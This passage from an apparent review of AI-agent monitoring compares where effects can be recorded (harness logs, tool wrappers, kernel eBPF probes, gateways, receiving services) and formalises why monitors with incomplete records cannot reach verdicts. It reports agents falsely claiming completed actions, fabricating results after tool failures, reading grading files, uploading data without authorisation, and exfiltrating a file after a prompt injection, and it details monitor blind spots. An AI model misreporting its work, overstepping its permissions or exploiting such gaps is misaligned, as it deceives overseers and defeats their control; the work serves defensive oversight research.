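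Process descent is the best of the three because an operating system can establish it without guessing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran each agent session in its own container, a closed-off environment, and traced every process descended from a single starting process. Each recorded operation therefore belonged to that session with certainty. But the scheduler starts the nightly job and the build server starts the committed code, so neither program descends from the agent. A database server that was already running when the agent sent its request doesn't descend from the agent either.

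A wider criterion would count every effect that would not have happened without the agent. This would include both delayed cases, but it has no natural stopping point, because committed code may run for years and other people will change it.

A more practical boundary is based on responsibility, so anything the agent leaves to run later stays under the agent's policy until someone with separate authority accepts it. The nightly job would stay subject to the folder rule every night. The committed function would stop being the agent's responsibility when a reviewer approved it, although approval without a real review would transfer responsibility in name only.

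To enforce this boundary, the monitor has to treat the creation of a job as an event, and the scheduler has to keep the agent's identity with the job. Otherwise the event at two in the morning will be attributed to the scheduler, and a policy about the agent will not apply to it. Zhang and Zhang similarly require that a sub-agent's authority be traceable to the parent's grant and no wider than it. Current coding agents mostly lack the means to enforce the boundary. The open problems Li and colleagues list include linking each action to the input that caused it and requiring fresh approval of old schedules when a session resumes.

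### How far an effect travels back towards the model

An agent usually learns what a tool call did from the tool's result, and many monitors read the same text. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of an unexpected effect appears in that text. The team selected 52 known vulnerabilities from 49 open-source projects that agent tools depend on. For each vulnerability, they built an input and an environment that would trigger it, ran a complete agent task, and recorded everything from the user's request to the agent's next action. Three researchers then analysed the records independently and settled their disagreements.

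In 51 of the 52 cases the vulnerability had a real effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted directory. The researchers followed each effect as far as they could:

- 32 effects (62.7%) were still recognisable in what the model saw.
- 15 (29.4%) appeared on the tool's return path, but the harness removed them before the model's next turn, by redacting text or fields or by converting images and embedded files.
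- 4 (7.8%) never entered the tool result.

A monitor that reads only the model's input could therefore have found at most 32 of the 51 effects. One that reads tool results before the harness edits them could have found at most 47. Finding the other four would have required a record from another source, such as the operating system. These are upper limits because the researchers knew which vulnerability they were looking for.

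Ji and colleagues built every case to trigger a vulnerability, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary use. They then developed OSCAR, which runs the vulnerable and repaired versions of the same software side by side and attributes the difference to the vulnerability. They tried it with five agent harnesses on tasks modelled on the harnesses' documentation, again under conditions that would trigger the vulnerabilities. Among 25 reachable vulnerabilities, OSCAR identified nine effects, four of which were absent from the tool result. In one of these four, a screenshot tool saved its file outside the intended directory.

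Even when an effect is recorded, it can be hard to tell which tool call caused it. On a separate test set, OSCAR recognised 27 of 28 real effects. It missed the other because it could not reliably link a change in an external resource to the tool call that caused it.

### Reported actions compared with the final state

Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with the resulting state of the system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the final state against the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), they told the customer that they had completed an action, such as a refund, that had not taken place. The share of failures that involved such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for one of the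 Qwen models.

Advani found 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, in which the agent had entered an explicit status. In 1,425 of them, the agent had entered "success". The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and the sample excludes agents that never reported failure.

These numbers are a serious problem for anyone who relies on an agent's announcements, but less of a problem for a monitor that reads tool calls. In the typical false success in the AppWorld runs, the agent performed a series of read operations and then declared the task done, so the missing write was visible in the sequence of calls. Announcements and calls can also disagree in small ways. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. In another run, an agent created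 two real calendar events for a flight booking that it had never verified.

The absence of an error is also weak evidence that an action was correct. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks of tau2-bench with GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The tools accept any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a booking that the airline's rules do not allow it to cancel. Here Eff(S, a) and Req(a) agree because the tool did what the agent asked, but the rules forbade that request in that state. Reddy and colleagues added checks that read the database before each write, and the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Results also improved in a smaller test with GPT-5.2.

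What agents claim after a tool fails depends heavily on how the tool reports the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) put faults into tools and found that 6–26% of the affected runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the share ranged from 10% to 25% across prompts, including cases where the agent gave no value but made up an excuse. Whether the tool's response flagged the failure mattered far more than the prompt. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9 with software that reports when a command is waiting for input.

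Comparing reports with the final state still misses effects that leave that state unchanged, such as reading a file or sending a copy elsewhere. Bühler and colleagues recorded the system calls of an agent on 77 tasks, three runs each. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent had read the files used for grading in 7% of cases. They also cite an incident disclosed by OpenAI. An agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public website without authorisation, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Checking the agent's answer would not have revealed the upload.

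## What can be seen from each place of observation

Catching an upload like that one requires a record of the effect itself. When the document agent emails counsel, the harness reads the tool call, the email tool composes the message, the operating system opens a network connection, a gateway at the edge of the firm's network forwards the traffic, and the mail provider delivers the message. The overseer could observe the email at any of these places, and each would give a different record of it.

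*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the coverage of such records from gaps in their fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant effects that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of the needed details that survive for each recorded effect. A log that lists every database query but omits the arguments and the returned data has full coverage and low fidelity. Such a log is enough to enforce a limit on the number of queries, but not a rule about whose data the agent may look up.

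### Five places to record an effect

The harness handles every tool call, so its log is the easiest record to get. Depending on what the developer chose to log, it can include the function, the arguments, the result and the conversation that led to the call, which lets a reader connect a file write with the request it served. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a system as having invocation-level logging only if it records individual calls, because a list of runs or of messages between agents does not show them. Even the most complete harness log does not record what a program does after it starts. The log also comes from the operator whose agent is being examined.

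A tool wrapper is code around a single tool. It receives the call, can refuse it, runs the tool and receives the raw result. It handles the call and result in the tool's own terms, such as the recipient of an email or the method of a web request. It can record more than the model receives, because the harness may edit the result before passing it on, as it did in some of the tests by Ji and colleagues. But a wrapper covers only calls to its own tool, and whoever supplies the wrapper, possibly a third party, decides what it records.

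In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for coding agents that do more than the user asked. Wrappers around shell commands miss the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, which never go through the shell, so Qu and colleagues also recorded each agent's own event stream and fingerprinted the files before and after every run. Comparing the fingerprints reveals lasting changes to those files, whichever program made them. Like any check of the final state, it misses reads and files that existed only during the run.

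An ordinary program cannot open a file, start another program or make a network connection by itself. It must use a system call to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, do it. On Linux, an administrator can use a technology called eBPF to attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel. These programs run whenever a process reaches one of those points, and can record the process, the file's path, the kind of access, the program started or the network address. They cover a script that the agent wrote a minute ago as well as a tool that the firm installed last year. They do not record the purpose of an action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that an operating system's usual measurements show which resources a program used, but not why it acted or whether it was allowed to.

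A kernel recorder also captures only what happens on its own machine. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, which presents a monitor called Argus, states that every effect of an agent crosses the system-call interface, but also notes that some tools are remote services. For those, only the request crosses the interface on the agent's machine, and the effect happens on a computer where Argus is not running. The machine's administrator controls a kernel recorder. Argus runs its supervising program under a separate user account, so the agent cannot change its settings or stop it.

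A network gateway forwards traffic between the firm's computers and outside networks. It can record the destination, time and size of each connection, no matter which program or machine behind the gateway made it. Local file writes never reach the gateway, and it can read the contents of encrypted traffic only if the administrator has configured it for decryption.

The receiving service is the mail provider, website or bank that acts on the request. Of the five places, it has the most direct evidence of whether the requested effect occurred there, because the others mainly record the request and the response. It has no record of what the agent did elsewhere, and it often cannot distinguish the agent from the person whose account the agent uses. The service usually belongs to another organisation, which decides how much of the log the overseer gets.

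The table shows how the law firm's seven effects would appear in each place if the agent and its tools ran on one machine, approvals came in through the harness, and email went to an outside provider over an encrypted connection that the gateway did not decrypt.

| Effect | Harness log | Tool wrappers | Kernel | Network gateway | Mail provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads a brief | Call, with path | Call, with path | File access, with path | None | None |
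| 2. Agent writes a summary | Call, with path | Call, with path | File write, with path | None | None |
| 3. Agent receives an approval | Approval, with address | None | Data without its meaning | None | None |
| 4. Agent emails counsel | Call, with recipient | Call, with recipient | Connection to the provider | Connection to the provider | Message, with recipient |
| 5. Agent runs a script | Call | Call | Program start | None | None |
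| 6. Script writes outside the folder | None | None | File write, with path | None | None |
| 7. Agent emails an unapproved address | Call, with recipient | Call, with recipient | Connection to the provider | Connection to the provider | Message, with recipient |
| Who controls the record | Agent's operator | Supplier of each tool | Machine's administrator | Network's administrator | Another company |

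The script's write appears only in the kernel's record, and the approval is recognisable only in the harness log. In the kernel and at the gateway, the permitted email and the forbidden one appear only as two connections to the same provider, so a monitor in either place cannot check the rule about approved addresses. It cannot check the limit of ten emails either, because one connection can carry several messages.

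Together, the harness log and the kernel record contain what the firm needs to judge all seven effects. *ContractWarden* (2026) likewise suggests combining its kernel monitor with monitors in the agent's own software, which have more information about meaning. The two records are enough here because the agent sent both emails through its email tool. If the script had sent a third email, the harness log would have no entry for it and the kernel would record only a connection. The mail provider's log would show the recipient if the script used that provider.

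### Meaning and reach

A record made in the kernel covers more programs than one made close to the model, but it contains less of an action's meaning. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile phones. When an Android app sends a text message, it passes its request to another program on the phone, and the kernel carries the request as a block of binary data. An ordinary recorder of system calls registers only a few generic operations, without the phone number, the message text or the function's name.

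In that case the data still contains the details, but the information needed to decode them is missing. Althaus and colleagues first extracted a table of Android's functions and their arguments, then copied the binary data in the kernel and used the table to decode it. On Pixel 9 phones they reconstructed ten security-relevant requests this way, including the text message. The method needs a table that matches the installed version of Android, and it would not help with data the app had already encrypted.

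Translating a policy down to the kernel is also difficult. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator write rules about reading and writing files, network connections and processes. Linux has no single "read" operation. Several system calls can read a file, and one copies data straight from a file to a network connection, so it needs permission to read the first and write to the second. ClawLess maps each system call to the permissions it requires. The agent runs on top of a user-space kernel, a program that handles most of its system calls in place of the machine's real kernel, and small programs check each call against the rules. If the mapping omitted a call that reads files, the monitor would receive the call but would not treat it as reading. Lu and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear whether the mapping is complete or how much overhead it adds.

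One of their rules shows what a monitor has to do when it has reach without meaning:

Read(file, agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬Write(connection, agent)

Once the agent has read a sensitive file, it is not allowed to write to an outgoing connection again. The rule is this strict because the monitor cannot detect whether the agent's later messages repeat the file's contents. The rule would stop the document agent from emailing counsel about a confidential brief, which is part of its job.

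Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, looked at how much meaning real policies require. They collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and found 1,361 policies in them. They sorted each policy by what a checker would have to observe:

| What a checker must observe | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or style of communication | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
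| Contents of files | 38% | Prefer one keyword to another in the code |
| One event in the operating system | 29% | Never modify code from an outside supplier |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run all tests before committing |

A kernel recorder that does not read file contents could therefore support at most 45% of these policies. Of the policies in the last three rows, 73.6% also needed knowledge about the project or the current task, which the kernel lacks. For example, "Run all tests" can be checked only once somebody has worked out which command runs the tests in that project. Zheng and colleagues let an agent that has read the project write the concrete rules, which the kernel then enforces. The agent can add rules but cannot weaken those that a higher authority loaded before the agent started.

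### Encryption and the rule "GET requests only"

The web-testing contract of David and colleagues permits GET and HEAD requests and forbids POST. When a program sends a request over an encrypted connection, it first writes the request in readable form, beginning with the method and the page. An encryption library then encrypts the whole request, and the program passes the ciphertext to the kernel, which sends it to an address and a port. At the kernel, the method is therefore no longer readable, and the length of the message is an unreliable guide to it because GET and POST requests can both be long or short.

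A monitor for this rule therefore has to read the request before encryption or after decryption. A wrapper around the agent's web tool can do this, but it misses requests that a script sends without using the tool. A gateway can decrypt the request, read it and send it to the website over a second connection. It can read requests from every program whose traffic it handles, as long as those programs accept the gateway in place of the website and a sandbox blocks every other route.

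A third place of observation, between the wrapper and the gateway, is the encryption library. With eBPF, an administrator can attach a recorder to the library and copy the text just before encryption. Although the recorder uses kernel technology, it covers only programs that use a library it is attached to. Argus reads the traffic between the agent and its model this way, and the paper lists the use of a suitable library among its assumptions.

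The rule "no writes outside this folder" has almost the opposite requirements. A gateway does not help, and a wrapper around the file tool misses writes made by a script. The kernel handles the path and the kind of access whenever a program opens a file. Encryption does not hide these, because a program that writes encrypted contents still has to name the file. David and colleagues therefore accept kernel hooks or a sandbox as the source of events about files and programs. A firm that wants to check both rules needs at least two places of observation and a way to merge their records into one trace.

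### AgentSight

Some systems record at two places and try to connect the results. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early one for coding agents that does not change the agent's software. One set of probes, at the encryption library, copies the agent's traffic with its language model, which contains the prompts and the model's responses. A second set, in the kernel, records events such as program starts, file openings and network connections. A filter in the kernel passes on only events from the agent's process and its descendants.

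AgentSight then has to work out which response from the model led to which events. It uses three clues:

- Process lineage: AgentSight builds a family tree of processes, so it can trace an action by a program back to the agent that started it.
- Time: an event counts as related if it follows a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the response may reappear in a later system call.

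AgentSight passes the combined record to a second language model, which looks for suspicious behaviour and explains what it finds.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. The largest slowdown was 1.1 seconds, and with so few runs, chance variation in the model's behaviour could explain part of it. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, later repeated the measurement on similar tasks with five runs each. They found slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, again averaging 2.9%, so the slowdown is probably small for this kind of work.

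In the most relevant case study, an agent had to download and build a small program. The instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt injection, and the agent read a system file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded everything from fetching the page to sending the file as 521 events, then merged them into 37. The second model judged that the actions did not fit the agent's task. An application log might have shown an ordinary build step, and a kernel record alone would have contained a file access and a connection with nothing to explain them. Merging makes the sequence readable for an overseer, but a monitor that enforces a limit on requests would have to count the original events.

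### Does the kernel record everything?

Monitoring in the kernel captures a system action only if a probe covers it, the filter lets it through and the record survives until a program reads it. In the *AgentSight* paper, Zheng and colleagues claim that with such monitoring "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". These actions do pass through the kernel, but the paper does not show that any of these three conditions holds for all of them.

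AgentSight attaches probes to relevant system calls, so its coverage depends on which calls its developers considered relevant. The later *ActPlane* paper, which shares several authors with *AgentSight*, claims only that the monitor checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Warden* that their kernel recorder tracks processes and ordinary file operations but not network connections, some other forms of file access or several kinds of communication between local programs.

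The filter causes a different gap because it follows the agent's process tree and so drops the nightly job that the document agent left with the scheduler. Bao and colleagues add that the time clue also fails, since the job runs hours after the model's response and the window closes after half a second. Their own system, AgentLoupe, stores a label with each file that the agent writes. A program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label, even if another process started the program after the agent had finished. In two case studies, these labels linked a delayed effect to the exchange with the model that had caused it. AgentLoupe slowed its three test tasks by 4.5–8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often a label spreads too far or fails to spread.

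Cui and colleagues used a similar method in Agent-Warden and compared it with an application-level record of the same run. In their test, the agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the machine read it later. Langfuse, a tool for tracing LLM applications, recorded the prompts and model calls but none of the process starts or file operations. Agent-Warden recorded the processes and files and connected the later reader to the agent, but it did not record the prompts. It reproduced the expected chain in all 120 runs, across two types of computer and two versions of the software, and added 0.2–3.5% to the running time. Every run followed the same script, so the result shows only that the recorder is reliable in a case it was designed for. Its labels also disappear when the computer restarts and may disappear when memory runs short.

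An event can be lost even after a probe has registered it. Kernel recorders usually place events in a buffer, from which another program collects them. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes how the buffer of Linux Audit, a standard recording system, overflows when system calls arrive faster than that program can write them out. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports losses of up to 90% under extreme load with Sysdig, another common recorder. Recorders designed to keep every event slowed other applications by as much as 59.1%. Jiang and colleagues instead made each thread process its own events. This lost no events in their tests and slowed applications by 6.58% on average compared with unmonitored Linux.

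These losses occurred under deliberately heavy loads. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model may never produce such a load, though a large build might. Tracers can also lose many events in less extreme conditions. On Android phones, Althaus and colleagues' system-call recorder captured 33% more calls than ftrace, Linux's built-in tracer, which suggests that ftrace missed about a quarter of the calls. Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight's filter to prevent data loss by reducing the number of events, but they do not report how many events AgentSight lost.

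Argus requires permission before an agent sends data over the network, changes files outside the workspace, deletes files that existed before the session or signals unrelated processes, and it blocks any of these operations that it cannot record. It lets the agent read files, start programs and write inside the workspace immediately, and checks these operations afterwards. Records of these operations can be lost when the buffer is full, but Argus counts every dropped event, so an overseer can tell from a count above zero that the record is incomplete. A count of zero rules out losses from the buffer, but the record may still omit effects for which no probe existed.

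Two of AgentSight's three clues, closeness in time and similar wording, are only evidence of a connection, unlike process lineage. If an agent works on two tasks in parallel, events from one can fall within the time window of the other. A build that runs for ten minutes produces most of its events long after the window has closed, so AgentSight must rely mostly on lineage to link them. A wrong link would leave the event in the record but attach it to the wrong instruction. This would not affect the folder rule, which does not depend on the reason for a write, but it could mislead an overseer who wants to know whether a lawyer's request or a prompt injection caused the write.

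Case studies cannot establish how complete a record is, because they show only that the system recorded the effects its developers were looking for. Measuring coverage would require comparing the record with an independent list of everything that happened in the run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 26 benchmarks and found none that evaluates the complete chain from an agent's sources through its steps to its results.

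### A measured comparison

The ActPlane paper provides the most direct comparison of places of observation. The test used 38 rules from the paper's collection, and an AI agent wrote three violations and two permitted runs for each. In one violation, the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call. In the other two, a program started by the agent caused the forbidden effect. ActPlane, which enforces its rules in the kernel, detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three monitors that worked on prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40%.

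The size of this difference depends on the mix of cases. Since a third of the violations were direct, a monitor that caught all of those and nothing else would have scored 33%. Zheng and colleagues report that all the monitors did about equally well on direct violations, and that the three working on prompts or tool calls caught almost none of the best-hidden ones. For an agent that only uses narrow tools, the kernel's advantage would be much smaller.

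ActPlane also missed almost a quarter of the violations, more because kernel events don't show what an action means than because some actions can't be observed from the kernel. A language model had translated each rule into concrete commands and paths, and some of its translations were too narrow. After feedback on which violations were missed, the model revised the rules once, and detection rose to 94.7%. Translations that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms.

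## When two histories leave the same record

Revising its rules helped ActPlane because the kernel's events already contained the information it needed. If the record lacks the information, improving the monitor won't help. Suppose the law firm's script had kept its name but written nothing. The tool-call log would have had the same six entries as on the real day, when the script wrote a file outside the folder. A monitor that reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases, even though the agent broke the folder rule only on the real day.

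### The observation function

A history h is the complete sequence of relevant effects in some period, whether or not anything recorded them. The observation function obs maps h to the part the monitor receives. It can drop an effect, as the tool-call log drops the script's write. It can also keep an effect but lose a detail, as a kernel record omits the method of an encrypted web request. Two histories h₁ and h₂ are indistinguishable to the monitor if obs(h₁) = obs(h₂).

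With this definition, the central limit on monitoring follows in four steps:

1. The monitor's verdict depends only on its observations, so its verdict on a history h is M(obs(h)) for some function M.
2. Two possible histories produce the same observations: obs(h₁) = obs(h₂).
3. The policy holds in h₁ and fails in h₂.
4. Since M(obs(h₁)) = M(obs(h₂)), the monitor gives the same verdict on both. "Satisfied" is wrong for h₂ and "violated" is wrong for h₁, so no definite verdict is right for both.

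The verdict depends only on observations almost by definition, because anything else the monitor receives about the period also counts as an observation. The argument applies to any M, from a short list of patterns to the most capable language model available. Whether two histories with the same record cause a problem depends on the policy. The two versions of the law firm's day do not matter for the limit of ten emails, because the agent sent two in each. To get a definite verdict on the folder rule, an overseer has to improve the record, change the rule, or show that one of the two histories could not have happened.

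### Four versions of the argument

In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask which evidence is enough to decide whether an agent may publish a piece of work. In their notation, S is the full state of the system, O(S) is the observation, and Y(S, a) is the right answer to request a in state S (1 for yes, 0 for no). They prove that a correct decision rule exists exactly when, for every request a, Y(S, a) has the same value in all states with the same observation. The argument above is one half of the proof. The other half groups the states by observation and defines a rule that returns, for each request, the one right answer shared by the group. A record with gaps can therefore be enough, as long as the right answer to each request never varies within a group.

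Li and colleagues give an example in which two writers contribute to a file and then exchange permissions. The file stays byte-for-byte identical, but the right answer to a request to publish it changes. They also tested language models on cases like this. The models succeeded in none of 32 cases without the facts about permissions and in all 32 with them, whether the facts came as raw receipts or in a structured format. Guessing yes or no would score above zero on a balanced set, so success probably required more than a lucky answer. The cases were constructed so that the hidden permission determined the right answer, so the scores don't measure how often such ambiguity arises in practice.

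Randomising the verdict does not help. If two states look alike, a monitor that returns yes with probability p in one does the same in the other. It is right with probability p in one state and 1 − p in the other, so its average accuracy across the two is one half. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) extends this to a series of observations. If safe and unsafe runs produce observations with the same joint distribution, the monitor raises an alarm equally often on both. Storing and reprocessing the transcript does not change this, so the monitor needs evidence from outside the transcript.

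*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to the moment when a side effect becomes permanent or visible to outsiders. A safeguard receives only a projection of the history up to that moment. If a history that violates the policy and a valid one have the same projection, the safeguard cannot reliably decide whether the effect should go ahead. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. A check on the message call alone receives the text and the recipient, but not the fact that the text derives from those logs.

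Cordon expands the record to include which earlier results each step uses, and it holds back outgoing messages until it can check the whole task. In a test of 45 workflows that each led to a violation, Cordon stopped all of them before the harmful effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those imitations, so Cordon's advantage over the original products may be smaller.

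Both versions assume a yes-or-no decision. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let an auditor answer "undecidable". They call an auditor's rule sound if it returns "supported" only when a claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. They use the same argument in Lemma 1, which states that if two possible worlds contain the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both.

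Zhao and colleagues illustrate the lemma with an agent that sends messages a and b with permission. In another world, it also sends c without permission but leaves c out of its log, so the log is the same in both worlds. If an independent gateway records c, the records differ, and the auditor learns that the agent sent it. To conclude that the claim is false, the auditor also needs a complete list of permissions that doesn't include one for c. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves a similar result for groups of agents. A monitor that receives only the pattern of links between their actions, without labels, cannot determine whether a required certificate exists or is valid.

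David and colleagues apply the argument to enforcement. They define a behaviour B as a set of traces, here the permitted ones, and call it observable if any two traces with the same observations are both in B or both outside it. A monitor enforces B if everything it lets through is in B (soundness) and it leaves traces already in B unchanged (transparency). Under their observation-boundary theorem, a monitor can enforce B exactly when B is observable and every violation shows at some finite point in the trace.

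This theorem is a schema that assumes both directions of the equivalence, so anyone who applies it has to prove them for a particular behaviour and monitor. The Lean proof therefore establishes very little on its own. Part of the forward direction is easy to prove. Suppose a monitor enforces B, a trace τ₁ is in B, and τ₂ has the same observations. By transparency, the monitor allows every event in τ₁. Because it decides from observations alone, it also allows every event in τ₂, and by soundness τ₂ is in B. The backward direction is harder because it requires constructing a suitable monitor. A monitor that refuses every event, for example, does not enforce B just because B is observable.

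The contracts of David and colleagues fall within this boundary, provided that the monitor receives every field the five checks use. A rule against malicious intent falls outside it, because a well-meaning model and a hostile one can produce the same events. David and colleagues' observation function works on one event at a time, so it can represent details missing from an event but not an effect that produced no event. The script's write therefore cannot appear in their traces, and only the Effect Observability Assumption rules it out.

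### Verdicts as knowledge

A monitor that may abstain needs a rule for when to do so. Bollig requires a definite verdict to be correct for every run compatible with the observations. This requirement comes from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in which an observer knows a statement exactly when it is true in all those runs. A verdict of "true" or "false" therefore means that the observer knows the answer, and "?" means that it does not. Knowledge in this sense depends only on the record and on which histories are possible, not on how clever the observer is.

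If the system has a finite model, a program can compute these verdicts by tracking every state the system might be in. It starts with the initial state and, after each observation, keeps every state the system could have reached through an event that could have produced that observation. Each state has a mark showing whether the statement in question is true there. If the marks on all the kept states agree, the observer knows the answer.

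The verdict on the law firm's approval rule is "false" because every history that matches the log contains an email to an address without an approval, provided that approvals can come in only through the harness. The verdict on the folder rule is "?" because the script may or may not have written outside the folder. This verdict could still change if the firm obtains more observations after the event.

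### Hidden faults that show later

Diagnosability theory is about whether an observer will learn of a fault that it cannot observe directly. Bollig explains it with four small systems. At each step, the observer may receive a signal, p or r. As long as no fault occurs, it receives p at every step.

| System | What happens if there is a fault | When the observer knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | One more p, then r for ever | Two steps later |
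| S₂ | p for ever | Never |
| S₃ | A blank instead of p at the moment of the fault, then p for ever | At once |
| S₄ | Any finite number of p, then r for ever | Eventually, but with no time limit |

In S₁ and S₄, the signal r appears only after a fault, so observing r proves that a fault occurred. But in S₄, however long the observer waits, some run contains a fault whose signal comes later. In S₂, a run with a fault looks exactly like a run without one.

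The requirement of a time limit D has a compact form:

G(e → X^D K P e)

The formula requires that at every point (G), if the fault e occurs, then D steps later (X^D) the observer knows (K) that it occurred in the past (P). Bollig proves that a system fails this requirement exactly when it has two histories with the same observations up to step k + D, one with a fault at step k and the other with no fault up to step k + D. This result adds a deadline to the argument from indistinguishable histories.

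The script's unseen write can be any of these cases except S₃, depending on what the firm does afterwards. Suppose that every midnight the firm compares the whole disk with the previous night's list of files. If the script's file is still there, the firm learns of the write within 24 hours, as in S₁. If the script deleted its file in the afternoon, the midnight result is the same as if the write had never happened, as in S₂. If the check instead runs only when the computer is idle, and the computer always becomes idle at some point, it will eventually find a lasting file, but nobody can say by when, as in S₄.

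Finding the file may still not show that the agent broke the folder rule. If a colleague could have saved it there, the record also matches a history in which the agent obeyed the rule. Either the disk check has to rule out the possibility that someone else saved the file, or a second record has to link the file to the agent.

When a check must detect faults by a deadline, the absence of an alarm is also informative. Bollig proves that a single observer detects every fault within D steps if and only if, whenever no fault has occurred so far, it can confirm that none had occurred up to D steps ago. So if the midnight check reliably finds every lasting file outside the folder, a clean result shows that there was none at midnight.

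The equivalence fails when several observers don't share their records. Suppose every forbidden effect leaves a sign in either the disk check or the gateway's log, but never in both, and a different person reads each. Whoever sees the sign can raise an alarm. But on a day without any sign, neither reader can rule out a forbidden effect alone, because its sign may be in the other record. They can confirm that no forbidden effect occurred only by comparing records.

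S₃ depends on the assumption that the observer notices when a step passes without a signal, as if a clock ticked at every step. Many logs do not meet this assumption. Bollig points out that without such a clock, an observer may not know how many steps have passed. The law firm's tool-call log has an entry for each call but no blank line where the script wrote its file, so the overseer sees no gap.

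### Could a model of the agent fill the gaps?

These verdicts all depend on which histories count as possible. Classical runtime monitoring assumes nothing about the system. In Bollig's terms, its model permits every sequence of events, so a monitor can never rule out a forbidden write that leaves no record. But overseers usually know something about their agents. With a good model of the agent, they could discard the histories it would never produce, and the remaining ones might all satisfy the policy or all violate it.

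In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) built monitors that use a model of the system to reason about events they can't observe. In one example, the policy requires an event a within the first 10 units of time and forbids an event b during the first 20. The monitor can observe a but not b. It observes a at time 0, between times 6 and 7, and between times 15 and 16. Without a model, the verdict is "unknown", since b could have occurred at any time.

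Now assume that b never occurs in the first unit of time or within 10 units after an a. The first a excludes b until time 10, the next one until at least time 16, and the last one until at least time 25. Together these periods cover the first 20 units, so the monitor can return "satisfied" at time 16, although it has no observations of b. More generally, Cimatti and colleagues prove that a stronger assumption never makes a verdict less specific.

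They also allow for wrong assumptions. If no history that the assumption allows fits the observations, the monitor returns a fourth verdict, "out-of-model". But this verdict detects only errors that show up in the observations. If b does occur at time 5, contrary to the assumption, the monitor still receives the same three a's, which fit the assumption, and returns "satisfied". The monitor cannot observe that event, so the model can be right for one history and wrong for another that leaves the same record. Because the verdict depends on the model, the overseer needs some reason besides the observations to trust the model.

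A tested restriction on where scripts can write would be a reason to rule out one of the two histories, but the agent's good behaviour so far would not, because the monitor was supposed to check that behaviour.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) learns a model from recorded behaviour. It describes each state by a list of true-or-false facts and counts how often one state follows another. In a household example, 31 of 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17%. The monitor uses these estimates to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the original task completion. An error bound based on the number of recorded runs limits how far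 the learned probabilities may be from the true ones.

These forecasts start from states the monitor can observe, so they do not reconstruct what happened unobserved. If the law firm trained such a model on its tool-call logs, the data would contain no writes by scripts, and the model would assign them almost no probability. The firm could do better by running a kernel recorder for a month. If 3 of 200 scripts wrote outside the folder, an overseer might estimate a chance of about 1.5% that a later, unrecorded script did the same. That estimate would help in deciding which days to investigate, but it would not justify the verdict "satisfied". It also holds only if later scripts resemble those of the recorded month, which they may not after a prompt injection.

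A model is more dependable when hidden effects follow fixed software rules. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, studied agents in business software, where assigning equipment to an employee might also change the equipment's priority without the tool's response mentioning it. A later transfer that looks permissible can then break a policy. Their harness, E-Ledger, checks every action against the policy beforehand, but they note that the check is "only as good as the state it receives".

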